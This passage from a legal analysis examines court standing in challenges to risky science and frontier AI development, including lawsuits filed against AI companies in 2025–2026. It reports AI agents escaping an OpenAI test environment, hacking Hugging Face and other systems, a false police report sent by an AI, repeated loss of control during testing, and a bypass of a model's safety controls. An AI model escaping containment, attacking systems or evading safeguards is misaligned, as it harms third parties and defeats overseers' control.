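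The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) lifted the general ban but kept the order against the potato experiment. NIH had recognised years earlier that altered organisms might spread, but the record of its review dealt with this in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The sentence said that few bacteria would travel and that many of those would die, but did not address what the survivors might do.

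The university objected that the Act binds only federal agencies. The judges replied that the university could not lawfully proceed without NIH's approval, and that an approval given without a proper study was invalid, so a court could stop the university as well. The same reasoning would apply to a private AI developer that needed a federal licence, if the Act covered the licensing agency's decision.

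The victory delayed outdoor testing. In 1985, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences applied to the EPA to test similar bacteria, and the agency concluded from the data that a small test would be safe. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the permit. By then, Monterey County had already imposed a moratorium, which forced the company to move its test. The first releases took place in California in 1987.

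NASA's Cassini probe carried 72.3 pounds of plutonium to power its instruments on the way to Saturn. The route took it back within 500 miles of Earth's surface, and critics feared that a mistake would make it burn up in the atmosphere and spread the plutonium around the world. The Hawai'i County Green Party and others sued in 1997. According to Johnson, NASA put the chance of such an accident below one in a million, and its figures implied about 5,000 deaths among 5 billion people exposed. Critics estimated between 200,000 and 40 million deaths.

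A federal judge in Hawaii held that NASA had considered the dangers carefully enough to satisfy the Act, and that he should not second-guess its expertise. The probe launched that October and passed Earth safely in 1999. By NASA's figures, an average person's risk of dying was at most one in a trillion, five million times smaller than the lowest estimate in the pesticide case. A risk that small could not have given anyone standing, but the judge did not rule on standing.

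Walter Wagner brought the next few suits. He feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert all the ordinary matter on Earth into a small, dense ball. He sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. In the first case, the government claimed immunity from suit, but the court did not rule on this. The New York court dismissed the second case for procedural reasons connected with the first. Neither court examined the physics, and the collider started in 2000.

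In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which they thought might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The district court in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September because the American contribution to the European collider was not a major federal action under the Act. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010, but for lack of standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact, and that the American government did not control the collider, so an American environmental study would not have prevented the harm. The collider had produced its first high-energy collisions in March 2010, five months before the decision.

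A German woman living in Zurich tried to make her own government act against the same collider. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010 because she had not coherently explained how the experiments could cause the damage, not because everyone on Earth shared the danger. The judges held that general distrust of established physics was not enough, and that the size of the feared harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from giving an explanation. This is nearly the opposite of the expected-value approach, in which a large enough disaster makes up for almost any improbability.

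### Why the claimants won or lost

Lawsuits delayed only two of these experiments, the one at Fort Detrick and the one with the potatoes. Both suits relied on the duty to study environmental effects, but so did the Cassini suit, Wagner's New York suit and the American suit over the Large Hadron Collider, which all failed. The duty helped challengers when the agency had neglected it. NIH lost because it had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread, while NASA won even though its study predicted thousands of deaths if the probe burned up. Once an agency has done its study, the Act does not stop it from going ahead.

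The bar on generalised grievances was a main ground only in Pauling's case, where the judges would have ruled for the government anyway. Weak evidence counted against the claimants at Fort Detrick, in the first Pauling decision and in both rulings on the Large Hadron Collider in 2010. The other claims failed because of procedure, the adequacy of a study or the limits of what a court can order.

This is a small group of cases, and courts decided the two that caused delays before *Lujan* (1992) tightened the rules on standing. A judge today would probably ask who lived near the potato field and what the bacteria might do to them. Winning under the Act has also become harder. In the alfalfa case, the Supreme Court held that a missing study does not automatically justify an order to stop, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) it told judges to defer substantially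 to agencies about what a study should cover. A similar gap in the paperwork would therefore probably not be enough for an AI claimant to repeat the success of 1985.

### Who should judge the danger?

Johnson objects that no judge in the Cassini and collider disputes ever decided whether the risk was acceptable. The agencies that wanted to run the experiments decided this themselves. People generally cannot sue the federal government without its consent, and the two main statutes that give consent fit these cases badly. The Administrative Procedure Act mostly deals with agencies that regulate other people. The Federal Tort Claims Act provides money after an injury and excludes matters of policy judgement, so it is little use to someone who fears that an experiment will destroy the Earth.

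He gives several reasons not to trust the agencies. They get the benefits of an experiment while the public bears most of the risk, and scientists' careers may depend on its going ahead. The Long Island laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger, and Judge Richard Posner noted that all of them either planned to take part in the research or wanted its results. One of their calculations put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent objected, they lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable". American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

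Another team calculated a limit of 1 in 500 million a year and announced that the collider would be safe for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the true risk were at that limit, the chance of disaster over that period would be about 63%. NASA made a different sort of mistake when it put the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at 3 in 1 trillion. Weeks after the probe passed Earth, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because some of the software used the wrong units.

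The usual reply is that judges would do worse. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit refused to review safety decisions about nuclear tests, saying that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate them. Even the judge who stopped the potato experiment disclaimed any ability to assess the science. Courts also hear from claimants who are wrong, and if a frightening story were enough to stop an experiment, very little research would be safe from a lawsuit.

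Johnson thinks generalist judges may nevertheless have some advantages, because they have no stake in the result. The collider reports partly support him. The worst errors in them concerned probability, not particle physics, and a careful judge could have understood them once somebody pointed them out. But it took another physicist to find them, and a judge would have had to decide whether to believe him or several eminent colleagues. The potato case suggests a more modest role, in which the judge checks whether the agency considered an obvious danger and leaves the science to others.

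Johnson's criticism of agencies applies at least as well to an AI developer that assesses the risks of its own training run. A licensing law would give that assessment to an agency that does not profit from the run, and he accepts that agencies can judge other people's conduct well when the law imposes proper procedures. His objection would apply again if the government trained a frontier model itself.

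## What has happened in lawsuits over frontier AI so far?

People who want to restrain frontier AI developers have so far relied on older law about nuisance, defective products, copyright and unfair business practices. They have lost at the first step in federal court. The more promising suits are in state courts, where most were weeks or months old at the end of November 2026.

### A Hawaii lawyer against OpenAI

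In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer, law teacher and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He asked for an order keeping the company's products out of Hawaii until it could show that it had put comprehensive safety measures in place. He didn't ask the judge to stop a training run, and a sales ban in one small state would hardly have affected one. His five claims all relied on state law and included negligent design and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community.

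In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt quoted warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders, and complained that the company had recently dropped important safeguards against misinformation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September because he lacked standing.

Judge Jill Otake found the harms Hunt alleged too speculative to be "certainly impending", and compared them to the chain of guesses in *Clapper*. She pointed to the complaint's wording, which said that professional jobs "could face" disruption, that tourism faced "potential" disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She also thought the harms were too general to count as concrete. Hunt had not alleged, for example, that he was about to lose his own job, or that a criminal had used ChatGPT against him.

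Otake quoted only the stricter of the Supreme Court's two phrases and did not discuss "substantial risk", which the Court had accepted as an alternative in 2014. The looser test probably would not have saved Hunt's case, because a list of things that might happen does not show how likely any of them is. But a claimant with better evidence should ask the court to apply the looser test.

Hunt also had to show that the danger affected him personally. Otake found nothing to distinguish him from anyone else in Hawaii. He pointed to his specialised knowledge of AI risk and his years of advocacy, but she said that neither gives a person standing in federal court. Among other cases, she cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a man with computer expertise had sued the Defense Secretary over the danger that the United States would launch nuclear missiles on a computer's warning. The appeals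 court called his professional insight "irrelevant". These rulings are unfavourable to an AI expert who objects to a run under the example licence law.

Hunt argued that the Hawaii Supreme Court has allowed people with technical expertise and a long involvement in public issues to sue. Otake did not dispute this, but said that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. Since all his claims came from state law, Hunt might have done better to file in a Hawaii state court.

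His case also failed on redress. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered comparable systems, and that Hunt had not claimed they were any safer. Otake agreed that banning one company from Hawaii would leave the others free to operate there. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and he relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right, and Hunt had none. A licensing law could most easily change this part of her reasoning, by giving outsiders such a right.

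Otake let Hunt refile every claim except one under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which binds the state and not private companies. She thought he "could conceivably" describe a personal injury that an order against OpenAI would remedy, but gave no example. He filed a new complaint and asked for an immediate restraining order, and on 9 October she told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The company repeated its two objections, that the harms were only potential and that shutting it out of one state would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). Otake had not ruled on the request when that report appeared on 16 October 2025.

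The judge did not need to decide OpenAI's other arguments. One was that the whole dispute was a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI also argued that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product. The nuisance argument does not depend on federal standing, so the company can use it in state court too.

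An earlier case in California had gone much the same way. In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge dismissed a complaint that mixed legal claims with warnings about AI's risks to humanity. Otake quoted the judge as saying that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but that the claimants were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge was objecting to the complaint's policy argument, not applying the three-part test. Still, his remark suggests how a busy judge is likely to react to a long account of AI's possible harms.

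### Two publishers whose articles trained ChatGPT

Hunt had no more connection to OpenAI's training than any other member of the public. Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers, had a much closer connection. They alleged that OpenAI had copied thousands of their articles from the internet, removed the authors' names, titles and copyright notices, and trained ChatGPT on the remaining text. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal statute, forbids people to remove that information when they have reason to know that doing so will help someone infringe copyright.

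A federal court in New York held that the publishers still lacked standing (McMahon, 2024, *Decision and Order*). They had claimed damages simply for the removal of copyright information from their articles. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that a breach of a statute must cause the claimant some real harm, and the publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT had ever given anyone a copy of an article without its copyright information. In her view, removing the notices from an article and keeping the result in a private data set did not resemble any injury that courts have traditionally recognised.

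The publishers also wanted OpenAI to remove the stripped articles from its training data, in case ChatGPT reproduced one later. Here McMahon did apply the "substantial risk" test. She reasoned that ChatGPT draws on so much text that there was only a remote chance it would copy from any one of the publishers' articles. The publishers had plagiarism statistics, but these came from an earlier version of the model.

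McMahon thought the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, and she left open whether that would count as an injury under some other law. She did not hold that training a model on someone's work can never injure them. Other writers and artists have relied on ordinary copyright, which gives the owner control over copying. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed 113 copyright suits against AI companies in May 2026, and one of them, a class action against Anthropic, had ended in a settlement.

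The decision does mean that a claimant must show more than that a company trained a model improperly. Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that in April 2025 McMahon refused to let the publishers amend their complaint because the new details about how OpenAI used the articles did not make the harm any more concrete. The publishers' appeal was before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in May 2026.

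Even a win for the publishers would do little for someone who fears a dangerous model, because the developer could remove the disputed articles or pay for them and then go ahead with the training run.

### A request to freeze five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The groups were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre case.

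*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the judge to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The order Hunt sought would have affected sales in Hawaii, while this one would prevent training runs, since companies usually train a new frontier model to get a more capable one. No other outsider's lawsuit has come as close to asking a court to stop a run before it begins.

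Such an order would be hard to enforce, even if developers could predict a model's abilities before training it. One model may be better than another at programming and worse at biology. The judge would have to choose how to measure ability, and perhaps decide what a company should do if it discovers halfway through a run that its model has exceeded the limit.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an actual event, which is clearly better than Hunt's list of possibilities. In July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. The complaint also describes attempts to break into a university's digital library and an Australian government health database, and a false report that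 an AI system sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

The legal claim is that all this breaks California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a claimant can take a breach of some other law and sue over it through this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

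- using AI to improve AI in a repeating cycle
- trying to build AI as capable as people in general, or far more capable (superintelligence)
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The fourth is the easiest to connect to an existing law, because unauthorised access to a computer is already illegal. The second is much harder, because no American statute bans the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits therefore have to argue that developing it is a public nuisance or breaks a California policy in favour of safe AI.

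California once let anybody sue under this statute on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, and in 2004 the voters tightened the rules. A private claimant must now have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. On its face, that rules out someone whose only harm is fear of AI.

The nonprofits therefore say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, Boston 25 News reported. This argument relies on the California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of acting against doctors in its network who referred patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250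 hours investigating the policy, advising members and dealing with officials. The court held that this could be a loss of money or property, since an organisation pays for its staff's time and cannot use those hours for other work.

The court required that the organisation had been pursuing a genuine mission before the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the spending be separate from the cost of suing. For example, if a children's charity pays an employee $5,000 to write a guide for parents on the dangers of a new chatbot, that spending could count, but the same amount paid to collect evidence for the complaint could not.

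Heat Initiative probably fits the rule fairly well. Its chief executive, in the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, described years of fighting for protections for children online and said that uncontrollable AI systems would make those protections inadequate. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to address concerns about AI, so the companies will ask what it would have done differently without the practices it is challenging. It would need to identify work it did in response to a particular practice, such as the release of a particular model. All four groups must also show that their spending resulted from the practices they want to stop. Money spent on the effects of existing chatbots is a weaker basis for banning models that do not exist yet.

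Federal courts would almost certainly reject this theory, as the Supreme Court did in the abortion drug case. The doctors' associations there had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair housing group sued a property company for lying to Black people about vacant flats. Justice Kavanaugh distinguished *Havens* because the company's lies had directly interfered with the group's housing advice service, whereas the associations had only chosen to spend money on research and campaigning. The same pay records could therefore be strong evidence in state court in San Francisco and carry almost no weight in federal court there.

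When California's voters changed the law in 2004, they declared that they wanted to stop suits by lawyers whose clients had no injury under the US Constitution's standing rules. If the US Supreme Court has since made those rules stricter for organisations, the companies can reply that California's rule should become stricter too. That argument is reasonable, but the Aetna decision binds the trial judge until the California Supreme Court overrules it.

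Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies either. If a federal judge found that the nonprofits lacked standing there, the judge would usually send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

By suing five companies at once, the nonprofits have also partly answered the objection that defeated Hunt, that a rival would take the defendant's place. Google could not make that argument about OpenAI, but a developer in China could still carry on.

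Even if the nonprofits have standing, a judge could end the case before trial. California judges sometimes refuse to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to take over a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to decide whether a chain of nursing homes had enough staff, partly because a state agency was better equipped to do it. The nonprofits can answer that no agency decides which frontier models are too dangerous to train. If Congress passed a licensing law, they would lose that answer, which might make this kind of state lawsuit harder.

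No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported, and no judge had ruled on the claims.

### Suits by state governments

A state's consumer laws generally let its attorney general sue to stop a practice that breaks them, whether or not the state has lost anything. In California, only private claimants must show that they lost money or property.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to sue, filing a case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the main claim is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could do serious harm, especially to teenagers. In September, Uthmeier asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without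 outside oversight.

The September request does not fit the June complaint very well. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents can easily order it to stop misleading them, or to add warnings and controls. Forbidding the development of the next model because OpenAI misled parents about one chatbot would take a longer argument. Uthmeier would presumably say that, given the company's record, nobody should trust its assurances about safety.

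Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. No court ordered the pause, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for it, since the hacking incident had become public in July. A voluntary pause can also weaken a request for a court order, because the company can argue that there is nothing left to stop.

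Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* said they accused the company of failing to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly. They want financial penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Researchers do not agree on how to test for that, so OpenAI could probably never be sure it had complied. The company responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The states had announced no ruling by mid-November.

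California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it develops its models. He filed in the same court and under the same statute as the nonprofits, and added a claim for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for two and a half days in July. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices.

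OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published technical reports on the July incident and strengthened its safeguards. No judge had ruled on California's claims when these news reports appeared.

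The California case is important because the alleged harm has already happened. OpenAI has admitted that some AI systems escaped from a test, so Bonta does not have to persuade a judge that an escape could happen. He still has to show that the company's conduct was unreasonable and that the orders he wants would make another escape less likely.

An outsider benefits from these suits only indirectly. She can urge the attorney general to act, but he can ignore her or settle on terms she thinks are useless. An attorney general has to win elections, which may explain why so much of the argument is about teenagers and so little about losing control of a superintelligence.

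The private party with the best claim over the July incident is probably Hugging Face. It could easily show a concrete injury traceable to OpenAI, but that would not automatically let it ask a federal judge to stop the next training run. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would likewise need to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to attack it again. That would be harder to show if OpenAI's new safeguards work, and even if they fail, Hugging Face may be no more likely to be attacked than any other company on the internet.

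### The export order and the customer who sued

All these claimants have sued companies, because no official had granted a permission they could challenge in court. The federal government has required a licence for a frontier model only once, and the requirement applied to using the model, not training it.

It happened ten days after President Trump ruled out licensing in his 2 June order on voluntary reviews. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

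On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that Amodei had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily because he thought the weakness was too narrow to justify it. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality as they logged on, so it turned both models off for everyone.

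The legal form was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

It is doubtful that the department had the power to send the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and that someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights, code or design. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In its favour, a foreign company could extract the technology without seeing it, by sending a model millions of questions and training a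 copy on the answers. But the department had also said that potential access alone is not a release. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, and did not explain why that rule justified cutting off everyone else.

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, and its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

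Legion had an easy case on standing. Its contract gave it a right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) noted, and it lost that access on a known date. A business that cannot use a tool it depends on has a concrete injury, and the cost can be estimated. The government had not ordered Legion to do anything, so Legion's injury depended on how Anthropic, an independent company, responded to the order. But Anthropic had turned the models off because of the order and had publicly called it disproportionate, so a judge could safely infer that it would turn them back on if the order were lifted.

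Suppose the government had lifted its restriction on Fable 5 and the resident near the data centre had sued to restore it. She would have had to show that someone would get around the safety controls, use the model to do serious damage, and harm her. Legion only had to show that its software had stopped working. Both would be objecting to the same kind of decision about the same model, but the law of standing makes it much easier to sue to expand access to AI than to restrict it.

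Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took advantage of this in September. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they accuse the companies of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow AI development. The injury they claim is that the slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. Their lead lawyer apparently shares the nonprofits' fears, since he said AI could kill everyone if private deals between the companies control its safety. But if his clients win, the result could be faster training.

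Legion's problem was the limited grounds on which it could challenge the Commerce Department, rather than standing. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's work under it from the APA's judicial review sections and from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments. So a customer with an undeniable injury could still be unable to argue that the department had ignored the evidence or failed to explain itself.

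Despite the exclusion, courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution, and they can stop one that plainly exceeds its legal powers. The second route is narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged an export restriction that the department had imposed over allegations of forced labour, arguing that the 2018 statute did not cover human rights. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction because such a challenger must show an obvious breach of the statute, not just the better reading of it. Legion argued that the order against Anthropic went beyond the export statute. The doubts about "release" might have won an ordinary case, but it is less clear that they would have met this standard.

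The department lifted its restrictions before a judge had to decide the case. It let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it withdrew the restrictions completely on 30 June, after 18 days and one week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to keep its commitments.

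Since then the government has influenced releases without any letter that has become public. In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls this a licensing system in all but name. It also reports that the administration finished its rules for the voluntary reviews in August and declined to publish them. Anyone challenging one of these approvals would have trouble finding a formal decision to show a judge, and OpenAI could say it had agreed to everything.

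## Does a licence requirement create an injury before anyone applies?

Suppose Congress has passed the example licence law, but no developer has applied for a licence yet. The resident near the data centre, the member of the safety group and the AI expert all suspect that a developer is about to start training, or has already started in secret, and want to go to court now.

The new law would not give any of them an injury in fact. It could make it easier to sue over an injury one of them already had, and Congress could help further by adding clauses. Different clauses would help different people, and they would help the safety group's member least.

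### Breaking a law is not enough

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued the operator of a website that sells information about people. Its profile of him said he was a well-off married father with a graduate degree, none of which was true. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile such reports to take reasonable steps to keep them accurate, and it lets consumers sue. The Supreme Court held that this right to sue did not by itself give Robins standing, because he also needed a concrete harm. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which decided that he had one. The article *Standing and Privacy Harms* calls the Supreme Court's opinion a "vague, confusing jumble".

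Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court was much clearer in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared only people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car salesman refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his name matched. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, but TransUnion had sent the alerts to businesses for only 1,853 of them during the period in question. Five justices held that the other 6,332 could not sue over the alerts. Justice Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. Congress had given these people a right to sue, but that was not enough because "an injury in law is not an injury in fact".

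He illustrated the rule with a factory in Maine. A neighbour whose land the factory pollutes can sue under a federal environmental law, but someone in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress passes a statute allowing her to, because the pollution has not harmed her. The safety group's member is in the same position as the person in Hawaii. A developer that trains without a licence has broken the law, but she still has to show how the breach harmed her.

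She can reply that Ramirez's class wanted damages, and that the Court's harshest remarks about risk concerned damages. Someone who wants an order to prevent a future harm can still rely on the risk of it, if that risk is imminent and substantial enough. But she would then have to show how likely the harm is, and suing over the missing licence may reduce the probability she can rely on. If an unlicensed run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing her, and licence conditions would have halved that, the breach would account for only a 1-in-2,000 chance. She could claim the whole risk only by showing that the agency would have refused the licence.

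The Supreme Court accepted in *Lujan* that Congress can still let people sue over real harms that courts had not previously recognised, such as losing the chance to live in a racially integrated community. Justice Kennedy, concurring, thought Congress could also define chains of causation if it identified the injury and connected it to the people it allowed to sue. Seidenfeld and Akre, in *Standing in the Wake of Statutes*, argue that this makes sense because Congress is better placed than judges to assess how serious a likely harm is and how a violation might lead to it.

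Congress might hold hearings and find in a licence law that AI agents have broken into companies that host AI models, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and that unlicensed training makes more break-ins likely. It could then let those companies sue over unlicensed runs, and a judge would have less reason to call the link between a run and a break-in speculative. But this works only for a definite class of likely victims. If Congress found that unlicensed training endangers everybody and let everybody sue, it would create a system in which virtually any citizen can sue virtually any lawbreaker, which Kavanaugh said it could not do.

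Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, suggested that the company might come to regret its victory, because state courts do not have to follow Article III and could hear the same claims. The safety group's member could try a state court unless Congress gave federal courts exclusive power to hear cases under the licence law. But the majority also said that letting unharmed people enforce federal law would intrude on the President's power to decide whom to pursue. That objection does not depend on which court hears the case, so it might also apply in state court.

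*Lujan* also mentions a cash bounty for a private person who wins a case for the government. The best-known example is the False Claims Act, which lets someone who exposes a fraud on the government sue and keep part of the money. The Supreme Court accepted these suits in 2000, reasoning that the government had in effect handed over part of its claim. If Congress fined developers for unlicensed training and gave a share to whoever brought the case, all three objectors could sue, wherever they lived. But claimants must show standing separately for each remedy, so a share of a fine would not give them standing to seek an order stopping the run. They also could not sue for a share until a developer had broken the law.

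### The neighbour of the dam

Congress has more power to let people sue when it creates a procedural right, meaning a right to a step such as a hearing or a risk study before an official decision. In a footnote to *Lujan*, Scalia imagined someone living beside the site of a proposed dam that needs a federal licence. The agency has not done the environmental study the law requires. The neighbour can sue over the missing study, even though he cannot show that it would change the agency's decision and the dam will take many years to build.

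This is the relaxed test for immediacy and redress that helped Massachusetts in the climate case and that Hunt could not use. An outsider would not need to prove that the agency would have refused the licence, but she would still need a concrete interest of her own. Scalia said that people at the other end of the country from the dam could not sue.

Losing only the chance to take part does not count as an injury either. The environmental groups in the *Summers* case said the government had denied them the chance to comment on timber sales. In the extract published by Oxford University Press as *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Court calls this "a procedural right in vacuo" (in a vacuum) and says it is not enough for standing.

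The D.C. Circuit's test is stricter than the footnote might suggest. In *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996), environmental groups complained that the Treasury had not studied the effects before extending a tax credit to a fuel additive made from ethanol. They argued that the credit would increase demand for the additive, and so for ethanol, corn and sugar, and that farmers growing more of these crops would pollute wildlife areas the groups' members visited. The court held that a claimant must show that the government's decision will probably increase the risk to a particular interest of hers. The groups could not show that farmers near those areas would grow more because of the credit. No American plant made any of the additive in the three years after the rule. Three plants then opened, with a capacity of up to 3,980 barrels a day, while existing plants could make nearly 103,000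 barrels of ethanol.

In *Florida Audubon Society v. Lloyd M. Bentsen*, Judge Rogers dissented for herself and three colleagues, arguing that the majority had misapplied standing doctrine to a procedural claim. The dissenters feared that the test would make suits over missing studies "virtually impossible", because a claimant would first have to do the investigation she wanted the agency to do. The majority denied this, saying that someone living next to a proposed dam would still pass easily. It admitted that a claimant whose injury is "difficult to locate" might struggle, but attributed this to the nature of the claim.

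The dissenters' objection is especially strong for AI. People want a risk study of a training run because nobody knows how dangerous the model will be. If an outsider has to prove the increase in risk before she can demand the study, she would need the study's findings to prove it. The harms are also very hard to locate. Unlike a dam, which floods a particular valley, a model could be stolen in one country and used against a hospital in another.

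So a right to a risk study would help the three objectors unequally, depending on what the study had to cover. If the study covered only the model's dangerous abilities, the resident could not use that right to complain about generator fumes, because *Lujan* requires the procedure to protect the interest she is relying on. If the study also covered water, noise and air around the data centre, she would be in much the same position as the dam's neighbour, as long as the run added to the damage the chips would do anyway. The expert and the safety group's member would have no comparable interest in either case.

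The agency's duty to study a run before licensing it does not arise until somebody applies. Before then, the agency makes only general decisions. If it raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations without taking the comments that the law required, it would breach the law before any application and free every run between the two numbers from the need for a licence. An outsider could sue over the missing comment period if one of those runs threatened her in particular. Otherwise, she would again have a procedural right without a concrete injury.

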